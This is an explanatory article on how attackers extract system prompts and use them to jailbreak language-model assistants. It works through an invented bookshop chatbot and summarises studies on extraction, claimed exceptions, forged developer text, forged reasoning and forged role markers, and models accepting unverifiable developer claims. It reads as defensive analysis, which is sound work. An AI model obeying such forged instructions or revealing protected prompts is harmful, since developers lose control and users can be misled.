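# Jailbreaking language and image models when the attacker knows the system prompt

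## What is a system prompt, and what does it mean for an attacker to know it?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. Most companies that build chatbots, shopping assistants and coding tools on these models rent a model instead of training their own. The developer tells the model what its job is in plain prose instructions called the system prompt. The model reads the system prompt before the user's messages, and the user usually doesn't see it. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, gives "You are a helpful financial assistant" as a typical opening.

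Many system prompts also list things the model must not do. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. People write jailbreaks for fun or to get the forbidden answer. System prompts leak, and some companies publish theirs, so a user may well be able to consult the developer's rules while writing a jailbreak. A prompt-aware attacker is someone who knows the system prompt and tailors the attack to it. Image generators raise the same issue, since many of them pass the user's request through a language model with its own instructions before generating the picture.

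An invented bookshop gives a harmless case to think with. The shop's website has an assistant, and the developer has written this system prompt for it:

> You are the assistant of Harbour Lane Books. Help customers choose novels and answer their questions about plots, characters and authors. Never reveal how a novel ends, unless the customer is a teacher preparing a lesson, in which case you may discuss endings freely. If you have to decline, say "No spoilers here!" and suggest another book.

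### How the system prompt reaches the model

Suppose a customer asks for a good novel about lighthouses. The website builds one document containing the system prompt, then the conversation so far, then the new message. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications also include text retrieved from elsewhere (here, perhaps, a publisher's blurb) and the output of software tools such as a stock search. A program then cuts the whole document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own number, so the model receives the document as one long row of numbers.

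OpenAI publishes the exact layout for its gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a special start marker and the name of a role. Another marker introduces the content, and a last one closes the message. There are five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. After the customer's message the application writes the opening of an assistant message and stops there, so that the "reply" is the model's continuation of the document from that point. When the customer writes again, the application sends the earlier question and answer back in along with the new question. (The names can confuse. In this layout the "system" message holds housekeeping such as the date, and the bookshop's text would go into the "developer" message, which is what most people mean by the system prompt.)

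OpenAI also ranks the roles, so that if instructions conflict, system takes priority over developer, then user, then tool output. But training only gives the model a tendency to follow this ranking. The role markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model computes each new word of its answer from all the tokens before it, including both the shop's and the customer's.

Databases once had a similar problem. A careless website would paste a visitor's text into a database command, and a malicious visitor could type something that the database then executed. Programmers solved this with the "parameterised query", which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never run the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that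 this solution can't be applied to language models, because they don't distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve the problem completely.

Experiments on models' internal activity support this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from that activity which role a piece of text has. They used identical passages with different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages from one of the roles registered as that role with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words. How a passage sounded affected the classifiers' results more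 than its label did. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A hard barrier between instructions and data may be possible in principle. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a model design that gives every token two internal representations, one for when it serves as an instruction and one for when it serves as data. Conventional models use the same representation for both. In tests, the modified models separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. ASIDE is a research design, though, and the bookshop rents a conventional model.

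### Where a safety rule can live

A rule against some kind of answer can be trained into the model, written in the system prompt, or enforced by separate software around the model, and the difference matters a great deal.

Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests whatever its system prompt says. Under the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, a model should obey developers and users except when an instruction falls into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. One example is a request for self-harm instructions. OpenAI calls its framework for deciding between competing instructions the Chain of Command (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). Refusal training would apply if a customer asked the Harbour Lane assistant for self-harm instructions, even though the shop's prompt does not mention self-harm.

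The rule against revealing endings, by contrast, exists only in the system prompt. Model makers have no reason to train their models to hide how *Great Expectations* ends, so without the system prompt the assistant will tell anyone who asks. The rule's effect depends entirely on the model's general tendency to follow developers' instructions.

Software outside the model can also enforce rules. An output filter could check each reply before the user receives it and hold back any that matches a stored list of endings. Or the shop could have teachers log in with a school account, and wait until the login succeeds before sending the model a prompt that permits endings. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a well-known catalogue of software risks, recommends this kind of arrangement for anything critical. OWASP holds that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control,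 and that if disclosing one causes a disaster, the developer had already made a mistake, either by putting a password in it or by relying on the model to check permissions.

Knowing the system prompt directly informs an attacker only about the rules written in it. The prompt doesn't reveal what refusal training covers, or what a filter looks for unless the developer described the filter there. So when someone reports that a leaked prompt led to a jailbreak, it matters whether the broken rule came from the prompt, refusal training or a filter.

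A system prompt can also strengthen or weaken trained refusals, so the separation is not perfectly clean. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024), an anonymous conference submission on models from 2023, gave an early demonstration. It used an automated tool to collect 300 jailbreaks that worked on each model with no system message, then replayed them with one in place. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, 31% still worked under a short message and 7% under a long one. On Vicuna-13b, a model without the same safety training, about 95% worked under either message. The test kept only jailbreaks that had succeeded without a message, so the starting rate was 100% by construction and the fall to 7% looks more dramatic than it is.

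In the reverse experiment, jailbreaks that the tool had found on Llama-2-7b-chat with the long message in place worked only 36% of the time without it, even though removing the message should have made the model easier to break. An attack apparently fits, to some degree, the system prompt it was developed against. The tool did not need to read that prompt, only to test attacks on a model that was running it.

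### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt extraction

People confuse three kinds of attack. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that others used it to mean jailbreaking.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants forbidden output, such as a Harbour Lane customer who gets the assistant to reveal the ending of a novel. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect the model against the wishes of its user or developer. For example, a publisher might hide a line in a blurb telling the assistant to recommend only that publisher's books. Here the customer is the victim. Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, word for word or in substance. In Harbour Lane's case, the attacker would want the paragraph about spoilers.

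The literature uses "prompt injection" more loosely than this. NIST applies the term to any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt, including text the user types, and calls the attack "indirect" when the text is planted. By that definition, many jailbreaks are also prompt injections.

Nayan and colleagues point out that success at one of these aims does not establish success at another, even though the techniques overlap and a jailbreaking trick may help with extraction. In the bookshop example, a customer might coax the assistant into reciting its rules in full, then ask how a novel ends and get "No spoilers here!" The model has disclosed the rule but still follows it. Another customer might get an ending out of the assistant by accident, without suspecting that a rule existed. In one of the attack scenarios in OWASP's entry, an attacker extracts a system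 prompt and then uses a separate attack to get past its instructions. The second step can fail even when the first has worked. A high extraction rate therefore shows that attackers can often become prompt-aware, but not what they gain by it.

### How much the attacker knows

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of knowledge an attacker can have about a defence. A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model, without knowing that there is a defence. A defence-aware attacker knows that a defence is running, but not its exact content. A rule-aware attacker knows the precise rule and can rework the attack against it.

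Their own defence is a program that scatters punctuation through the user's message before the model receives it, to break up the delicate wording on which many jailbreaks depend. But the scale also applies to system prompts. At Harbour Lane, the unaware customer asks for an ending. The aware customer has met "No spoilers here!" a few times and concludes that the model has an instruction about it. The rule-aware customer, who corresponds to the prompt-aware attacker, has read the paragraph and knows about the exception for teachers.

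OWASP expects attackers to work out many of a system prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching what it does, even if they never see the wording. A patient customer could learn that endings are off limits and that first chapters are allowed. The exception for teachers would be harder to discover this way, but anyone could read it in a published prompt.

Most experiments test attackers at the bottom of the scale. Reš and colleagues tested only the unaware attacker, and they claim no robustness against someone who knows the rule. They used static attacks, which are fixed in advance and not adjusted to the defence. Adaptive attackers revise their attacks in response to the defence or the target's replies, and they can succeed far more often. Willison's *Prompt injection* summarises a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested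 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. With adaptive attacks, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, let through 28% of static attacks and 99% of automated adaptive ones.

A prompt-aware attack is adaptive by definition, but many adaptive attacks are made without knowing the prompt. The adaptive attacker in Nayan and colleagues' threat model, for example, never sees the system prompt and learns only from answers and refusals. If an adaptive, prompt-aware attack beats a static one, the comparison alone cannot show how much of the gain came from reading the prompt and how much from being allowed to keep trying.

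Knowing the system prompt is also different from knowing the model itself. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system, including the weights, "white-box", one with minimal knowledge "black-box", and anything in between "gray-box". An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the odds of a given answer, and can use those calculations to search for a jailbreak. If they can also alter the weights, they can remove refusals by further training, which no user of a website can do. Knowing the bookshop's system prompt doesn't make any of this possible. And if Harbour Lane uses a freely downloadable model, anyone can have the weights and still not know what the system prompt says about the teachers.

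### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output, and the defence success rate is the share that the defence stops. The two rates often do not add up to 100%.

Suppose customers make 200 attempts to get an ending out of the assistant. It gives the ending away in 50, refuses outright in 90, and rambles, hints or confidently describes the wrong ending in the other 60. The attack success rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. If every attempt that fails to produce the ending counts as a success for the defence, the defence success rate is 75%. If researchers count only explicit refusals, as some do, the defence success rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%, and the attack and defence rates add up to 70%.

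Real results also include answers that fall between clear success and clear refusal. Reš and colleagues had a language model grade each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 10 (complete compliance with the harmful request). With their defence running, 26.9% of answers scored 8 to 10 and 50.1% scored 0 to 2, leaving 23% in between. One rival defence they tested, an instruction in the system prompt to put safety ahead of helpfulness, raised the share of near-refusals from 6.1% to 31.9%. But the share of near-complete compliance was also slightly higher, at 54.8% against 49.8% with no defence. Counting only refusals would therefore make the instruction look successful even though it did not reduce near-complete compliance.

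The method of judging matters too. Some researchers search the answer for stock refusal phrases, which takes little compute but is error-prone. Others use a trained classifier or a second language model as judge. Reš and colleagues checked their judge against human graders, who agreed with one another only moderately.

A success rate per attempt understates what a persistent person can do. At 25% per attempt, a customer who tries ten times has about a 94% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent, though in practice they seldom are. Willison says of security in general that "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

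## How do attackers learn a system prompt?

A developer may publish a system prompt, include it in software that people can inspect, or leak it by accident. Otherwise, an attacker can try prompt extraction, which means getting the model to reveal the text. Researchers have mostly studied extraction, but the other routes take less skill and are enough for several well-known products.

### Prompts that anyone can read

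xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has put Grok's system prompt on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used that copy to check an extraction method described below. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its claude.ai website and phone apps on a page of its release notes, *System Prompts*.

Much of this text is mundane. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that is of no use to a jailbreaker. It describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. Both events happened after the model's training data ends.

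Some system prompts are in software that runs on the user's computer. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both coding assistants, are open source, so Zheng and colleagues could read the prompts in the code. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, reaches users as a software package, and a group called Piebald AI extracted its prompts and published them. This method depends on where the program assembles the prompt. Harbour Lane's website does so on the shop's server, where customers can't look. If the shop released an app that assembled the prompt on the customer's phone, a customer could find the exception for teachers without talking to the assistant.

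### Leaks

Harbour Lane's prompt could also leak by accident. An employee might paste it into a support forum, or a badly configured website might print it in an error message.

People often call a system prompt "leaked" when a stranger has deliberately extracted and posted it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites GitHub collections of prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. GitHub users have bookmarked these collections over 137,000 times. Anyone can find a posted prompt with a search engine, so other attackers don't need to extract it again.

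A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny extracted the full prompt and tool definitions for Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Code and posted them within hours of the model's launch in November 2026, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The file has 953,659 characters, about 30 times as many as the 31,881 in the prompt that Anthropic published for the model on launch day.

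The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic's release notes cover the chat apps, and about a third of the leaked file describes 128 tools the assistant can use. But the file's rules on behaviour, memory and safety take up another 196,000 characters, six times the length of the whole published prompt. These rules include an instruction to ignore forged messages that claim to lift the model's restrictions.

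Copies also go out of date, so an attacker with an old one may be studying rules that no longer exist. Anthropic said it had cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because its Fable 5 models work better with less instruction, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. The leaked files, however, grew nearly eightfold between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The figures probably conflict because the leaked files include tool definitions and the 80% does not.

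### From hand-written queries to automatic search

Early attackers wrote their extraction queries by hand. In 2023 Zhang and Ippolito collected queries that people had shared online and measured how often they worked. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automated search for queries, using a model whose weights were available and a series of stand-in system prompts. For each candidate query, the search calculated how likely the model was to respond by repeating its prompt, and which changes to the query would make that more likely. It first targeted only the opening words of each prompt, because a model that has begun to recite a text tends to continue, and then lengthened the target step by step.

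The researchers sent the finished queries to applications they didn't control and kept the text that the answers had in common. On 50 applications hosted by Poe, a platform for custom chatbots, this recovered the exact system prompt in 68% of cases, compared with 20% for hand-written queries. So an attacker could do the heavy computation on one model of their own, then use the resulting queries on other people's applications.

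Two years later, extraction from live applications looked easier still. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried queries from open security communities on 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms. Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform leaked their prompts. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction to keep them secret.

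Yang and colleagues asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leaks. For the other leaks, they sent the same query ten times, required at least seven answers with the same content, and had two researchers review the logs separately. This procedure filters out prompts that the model makes up anew each time, but it could miss a made-up prompt that the model repeats consistently.

A model that refuses a plain request for its system prompt may still reveal it when the request is framed differently. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts and kept the 46 that all seven of their test models protected when asked directly. They then presented the request as a formatting task, and some formats extracted protected content more than 90% of the time. The models were mostly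 small or old, and a partial paraphrase counted as a leak. But because the study kept only prompts that never leaked under direct requests, the new framing accounts for the whole increase.

### JustAsk and its 41 models

Zheng and colleagues first asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it complied. Its subagents, helper models with their own prompts, initially refused to share them, but revealed them after the researchers told Claude Code to question them more cleverly. The researchers then built a system called JustAsk to test whether an AI agent could also extract prompts from other companies' models. They first reported on JustAsk in January 2026 and revised the paper in June.

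JustAsk has 28 techniques, half of which take a single message and half several turns. Some rely on unusual formats and others on persuasion, such as flattery or a claim of authority. The researchers wrote all of them in advance. What the agent learns is which technique to try next on a particular target, and it picks the one with the highest value of

r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts with all techniques together. The second term favours techniques the agent has neglected. After ten attempts, a technique that worked in three of its five tries scores about 1.56. One that failed on its only try scores about 2.15, so the agent gives it another chance.

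Zheng and colleagues made up to 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models and report success on all of them. Closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, took 4.8 turns on average. Models with downloadable weights took 2.4, and versions that hobbyists and small companies had modified took 1.3. For 33 of the 41 models, a single question asking the model to reflect on itself was enough. OpenAI's GPT models were the most difficult, and one of them took 11 turns.

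Attackers may not need such an elaborate system. In a side test with a known prompt, the researchers also replayed a fixed list of hand-written queries. On DeepSeek V3, the list recovered text with a similarity of 0.95 to the original, compared with 0.75 for JustAsk. JustAsk did better only on GPT-4o, by 0.73 to 0.70.

### What "success" meant

Zheng and colleagues had no original system prompt to compare with for most of the 41 models, so they judged success by how well a model's answers agreed with each other. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists A and B is A·B / (|A| |B|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers compared answers from the same technique, then answers from different techniques, and averaged the two results into a consistency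 score. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction.

They chose the 0.7 threshold after looking at how the scores were distributed, and the perfect success rate depends on it. The rate falls to 90.2% at a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85.

A bigger problem is that a model can give consistent answers without quoting a system prompt. A chatbot asked about its instructions may well answer that it tries to be helpful and honest and declines harmful requests. It could give that answer every time without a system prompt, because training gave it those habits. Zheng and colleagues' example of a successful extraction is a pair of answers much like this, with a similarity of 0.891. They also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Developers who use a model this way normally write the system prompt themselves,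 so some of the 41 models may have had no hidden text to reveal.

The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their maker. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, claimed three different makers depending on the technique. StepFun is very unlikely to have written that into a system prompt, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to training on text from other companies' models.

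Still, JustAsk can recover real prompts. The text it obtained from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the version xAI published, and included the same tags and product details. The similarity was 0.94 for one of Claude Code's subagents, measured against the text from the dismantled package. It was 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI, whose original prompts are in their public code.

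Grok, though, answered without resistance, and it was the only one of the 41 models to give its prompt word for word. Zheng and colleagues class 2% of recoveries as verbatim, 29% as strong paraphrases with specific rules and priorities, and 68% as weak paraphrases with a basic identity and generic guidelines. By that count, JustAsk got something specific out of roughly three models in ten, which I think is a fairer figure than 100%.

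### Planting a secret

Planting a secret in the system prompt avoids the problem of habits. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models on OpenRouter a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. No model could have learned the code in training or guessed it, and only an exact copy in an answer counted as a leak. The attacker was Nevan, an AI agent that ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and was steered by a human researcher. Software blacked out the code in everything Nevan saw, so the agent couldn't carry it from one model to the next.

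The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 17 were untestable, for example because they produced only audio, so the rate among testable models was 86%. Many of the successful requests asked for a reworked version of the instructions, often in another language. Most of the foreign-language successes were in French, but the agent tried French first and stopped testing each model after one success, so the count doesn't show that French works best.

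Fifty models did not reveal the code, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and most of the other recent flagships. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did reveal it. In the last phase, some 2,700 further conversations produced one more code. The "eight in ten" figure therefore reflects a catalogue with many small, old and role-playing models, and the newest models from the leading companies did far better. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues warn that resisting these techniques doesn't prove a model secure, and that a model might protect a customer's card number more carefully than a meaningless code.

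### Agents that show only their actions

Chatbots show an attacker their whole answer, but many agents show only their actions, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. Agents' prompts also tend to be long and full of tool descriptions. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ExtraHerO, an attack designed for these conditions. It starts with a template of what system prompts usually contain. A language model compares each reply with the template, notes what is missing and writes the next question. The attack recovers the prompt section by section, using the parts it already has as context. It stops when replies add little new information and starts over when they look made up.

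Li and colleagues tested the attack on 150 chatbot prompts, ranging from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens, and on six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer by reading the screen. All ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. To extract the agents' prompts, the researchers used prompt injection. They put the attack text on a web page, where the agent read it and typed its reply.

To grade the results, Li and colleagues preferred to measure similarity of meaning, along with the share of the prompt's key terms (names, tools, rules) that the attack recovered, because measures based on shared words can score a false version above a correct one. In their example, the original prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things scores 84 out of 100 on a common word-overlap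 measure, while a correct but terse version scores 27.

On chatbots, ExtraHerO reached 75% similarity and recovered 31% of the key terms, while the best scores among five rival methods were 63% and 20%. The results on agents varied widely:

| Agent | Operates | Similarity of meaning | Key terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | phone | 82% | 77% |
| AppAgent | phone | 83% | 33% |
| BrowserUse | web browser | 86% | 27% |
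| SeeAct | web browser | 78% | 4% |
| Agent-S | computer | 87% | 35% |
| UFO | computer | 79% | 17% |

The similarity scores in the table barely vary, while the share of key terms ranges from 4% to 77%. SeeAct's recovered prompt has a respectable similarity score but contains almost nothing specific. The similarity scores in this study and in JustAsk are not directly comparable, but the table is a good reason to doubt that a score of 0.7 shows an attacker has learned the rules.

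Li and colleagues then used the recovered prompts in a second attack, which tried to make the chatbot print a fixed, harmless phrase. It worked 13% of the time without a recovered prompt and 77% of the time with one from ExtraHerO. But the output of a rival method that had recovered only 0.3% of the key terms still raised the rate to 41%. The researchers had also reworded the attack when they added the recovered text, so some of the gain must come from the new wording or from the mere presence of text that resembles a system prompt. Recovered prompts generally helped in attacks on the agents too, though the success rate fell on BrowserUse.

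### Does an attacker need the exact words?

Suppose three customers try to extract Harbour Lane's prompt. The first gets it word for word. The second gets a loose summary, that the assistant may reveal endings only to teachers preparing lessons. The third learns only that the assistant is friendly and avoids spoilers, which an afternoon of ordinary use would also have shown. The summary is as useful as the exact text to someone who wants to know how a novel ends, because it includes the exception for teachers.

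Exact wording matters more when an attacker wants to steal secrets contained in the prompt, since a key with one wrong character is useless. Yang and colleagues found passwords, access keys or similar secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, including a travel planner's key to a commercial map service. A close match is also useful to someone who wants to clone an application or rehearse attacks on a private copy of it.

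Paraphrases can also contain inventions. One of Li and colleagues' test prompts was for a warehouse stock assistant, and ExtraHerO recovered all its key terms, including the rule about what to do when fewer than ten units remain. The recovered version also gave the assistant duties in quality control and regulatory compliance that weren't in the original. It still scored 100%, because the key-term score doesn't penalise additions. An attacker without the original couldn't tell the real rules from the invented ones by reading them, but could often do so by testing them. The customer with the summary, for example, needs one more message to learn whether the assistant makes an exception for teachers.

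## How can knowing the rules help someone get round them?

A customer who has read Harbour Lane's prompt could look for something the spoiler rule doesn't cover, or claim to be a teacher. They could write a message that resembles the shop's own instructions, or tell the assistant to drop the rule. They could practise on a private copy of the assistant. If the prompt named any software tools, they could use those names. Experiments support some of these six methods, while the support for others is mostly argument.

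### Faulty rules and weak enforcement

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) distinguishes failures of definition, where the rule describes the wrong thing and so technically allows an unwanted answer, from failures of enforcement, where the rule is fine but the model breaks it.

To study enforcement alone, researchers chose the unambiguous rule that a model must never write the word "purple". They trained three small models on nearly 3,000 questions that invite the word, until each model avoided it in every test answer. Then they ran an automated search for strings of characters that, when added to a question, would make a model begin its answer with "Purple". With these strings added, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

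One of the trained models also gave an example of what a failure of definition would look like. When asked what colour red and blue make, it said they make a colour intermediate between the two. This answer obeys the rule, but if the real aim had been to keep the colour secret, the rule would have been the wrong one.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why enforcement fails, based on a study of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since replaced. One, which it calls competing objectives, is that training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other. For example, if the model follows an instruction to open its answer with a cheerful acceptance, a refusal becomes an implausible continuation.

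Their other cause was mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training never covered. GPT-4 could read Base64, a code that turns text into an apparently random string of letters and digits, but it often failed to refuse requests in Base64 that it would have refused in plain text. Three years later, Zheng and colleagues still used these two causes to classify the techniques in JustAsk.

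Wei and colleagues' account fits the bookshop fairly well, although they were explaining failures of refusal training and the spoiler rule exists only in a prompt. Harbour Lane's prompt also has competing objectives, since the assistant must answer questions about plots without revealing how they end. And no training in following developers' rules can cover every way a customer might phrase a question.

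### Finding what the wording leaves out

The spoiler rule covers only "how a novel ends", so it leaves out plays, short stories and twists in the middle of a book. A customer can also often learn how a novel ends by asking about the situation at the start of its sequel. In all these cases the assistant can give away the plot without breaking any instruction, because the rule defines spoilers too narrowly.

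A rule's exact wording is more useful to an attacker than a summary. "No spoilers" and "never reveal how a novel ends" have much the same gist, but only the second leaves out plays. A paraphrase from an extraction attack could easily lose that detail or suggest a loophole that doesn't exist. Even with the exact words, the attacker relies on the model reading them literally. A capable model may apply the rule's purpose instead and refuse to reveal how *Hamlet* ends.

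The experimental evidence is indirect. *Breaking the Code* (2025) tested coding agents with requests for malicious software and found that removing openly malicious words from the requests raised the success rate substantially across models. The attackers had no rules to read, so they guessed which words might trigger a refusal. This suggests that people can find many gaps of this kind without seeing any instructions.

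Some system prompts list what the model should treat as an attack. Yang and colleagues found rules for recognising jailbreaks and injections in 0.8% of the applications that leaked their prompts, mostly on one platform. They argue that such rules show attackers exactly which conditions lead to a refusal, but did not test attacks based on the rules.

A broader rule can close loopholes, but it can also block harmless answers. If Harbour Lane banned all discussion of plots, the assistant could hardly recommend a book. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they filtered a model's answers on an ordinary reading-comprehension test, using a classifier that researchers use to detect harmful answers. The classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers.

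The shop could instead state the purpose of the rule, perhaps by asking the assistant not to spoil any story for someone who hasn't finished it. That would cover plays and sequels, but it would leave more to the model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence.

### Claiming an exception that the model can't check

The most useful part of the prompt for a customer who wants to learn an ending is the rule that lets the assistant discuss endings freely with teachers. The customer can say that they teach English and are preparing a lesson on *Great Expectations*, and the assistant has no way to check. To do this, the customer only needs to know the gist of the rule.

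The problem is mainly that the exception is poorly defined. The shop meant to make an exception for teachers, but the model can only make one for people who say they are teachers. Zheng and colleagues raise the same concern about a model that allows detailed answers in an "educational context", since an attacker who learns of that condition can try to meet it. They argue this but don't test it.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether knowing the rules helps an attacker. They built an automated attacker called CRAFT, which reads a company's full customer-service policy before talking to its AI agent. One part of CRAFT invents false premises, such as a claim to have bought travel insurance. Another lists true facts to leave out, for instance that the customer has simply changed their plans. A third conducts the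 conversation.

Nakash and colleagues ran CRAFT on 20 airline requests that the policy forbade, with four conversations for each. With GPT-4o playing both attacker and agent, CRAFT got the agent to take the forbidden action in 70% of conversations. Without the part that invents false premises, the rate fell to about 47%. Without the list of facts to omit, it fell only to 67.5%, a difference of two conversations out of 80. The researchers consider the omissions important, but these figures suggest that the false premises mattered more.

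The airline's agent could also query a database, so it may have been able to check some of the claims it accepted. In those cases, it would have failed to enforce its rules.

A second set of tasks, in a retail shop, required the agent to authenticate customers before acting on their accounts and gave it a tool for doing so. CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o only 2.5% of the time on these tasks. They differ from the airline tasks in other ways, but we would expect a lower rate if attackers have more trouble with a condition the agent can check. The agent still had to use the tool, however, and CRAFT succeeded in 31.7% of the retail conversations against Qwen2.5-70B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

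A model may also accept a user's claim after running a test that cannot verify it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chatbots that the user had helped to develop them. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked them to test it with questions of their own. Claude declined, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers could show only that the user was knowledgeable. Qwen, Mistral and Llama set a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The researchers had prepared those answers partly from public information about the models, and no model had an independent record to check them against.

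Qwen and Mistral then said that the verdict gave the user no new permissions. Harbour Lane's prompt doesn't separate who someone is from what they may do. It makes permission depend on the customer's job, and the model decides what that job is. Adding a short quiz on lesson planning might make the check seem more rigorous while leaving the assistant just as easy to fool.

Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity must come from a separate security component, as it would if Harbour Lane had teachers log in. Instructing a model to demand proof is less effective. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studied chains of AI agents in which a claim of authorisation can lose its "unverified" label before it reaches the model that approves the action. Instructing the approving models to require verified authorisation removed the effect of the lost label in two Qwen models but made it worse in a smaller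 one. A Llama model began to reject many properly authorised requests.

### Passing for the developer

A prompt also shows an attacker what the developer's instructions look like, including any headings, tags and typical phrases. A customer could write a paragraph in the style of Harbour Lane's prompt saying that the shop has dropped its spoiler policy. If the model treats this as the shop's text, it will follow the new policy and fail to enforce the original rule, even though that rule was clear.

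There is good evidence that imitation can work in general. As described earlier, Ye and colleagues found that how a passage sounds affects which role a model assigns to it more than its label does. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and then rely on it. To exploit this weakness, Ye and colleagues built an attack that adds text to the user's message that imitates such reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed.

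Six OpenAI models complied with 313 harmful requests at most 4% of the time when the requests were made plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, the success rate rose above 80% on three models and to between 17% and 52% on the three versions of GPT-5. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. The attack evidently depended mostly on the style of the reasoning, because success fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style.

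An attacker can also forge the markers that separate one speaker from another. In *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user's message contains markers that make part of it look like an earlier assistant reply or a new system message. Invented conversation histories reached success rates of 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o within ten queries.

Neither attack requires the system prompt. The attack on reasoning needs examples of how the model reasons, and the attack on conversation history needs the layout of the markers, which many model makers publish. Developers can't easily switch to a secret layout. When Meng and colleagues retrained a small Google model to use a different one, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

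Knowing the system prompt would let an attacker copy its style in a forged instruction, but that may help less than it seems. Ye and colleagues also measured how strongly models internally represent text as coming from the system. The signal was strongest at the beginning of the document and weakened steadily after that, and inserting system markers had no effect. A customer's message always comes after the shop's prompt, so even an excellent forgery starts at a disadvantage. The experiment didn't test whether models obey such text, so it doesn't rule the method out.

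Applications can block forged markers by converting any markers in a user's message to ordinary characters. Forged style is harder to block, because an ordinary customer might also use headings or a formal tone. The leaked prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 includes an instruction to ignore forged messages, so at least one developer has tried to prepare its model for them.

### Naming a rule to cancel it

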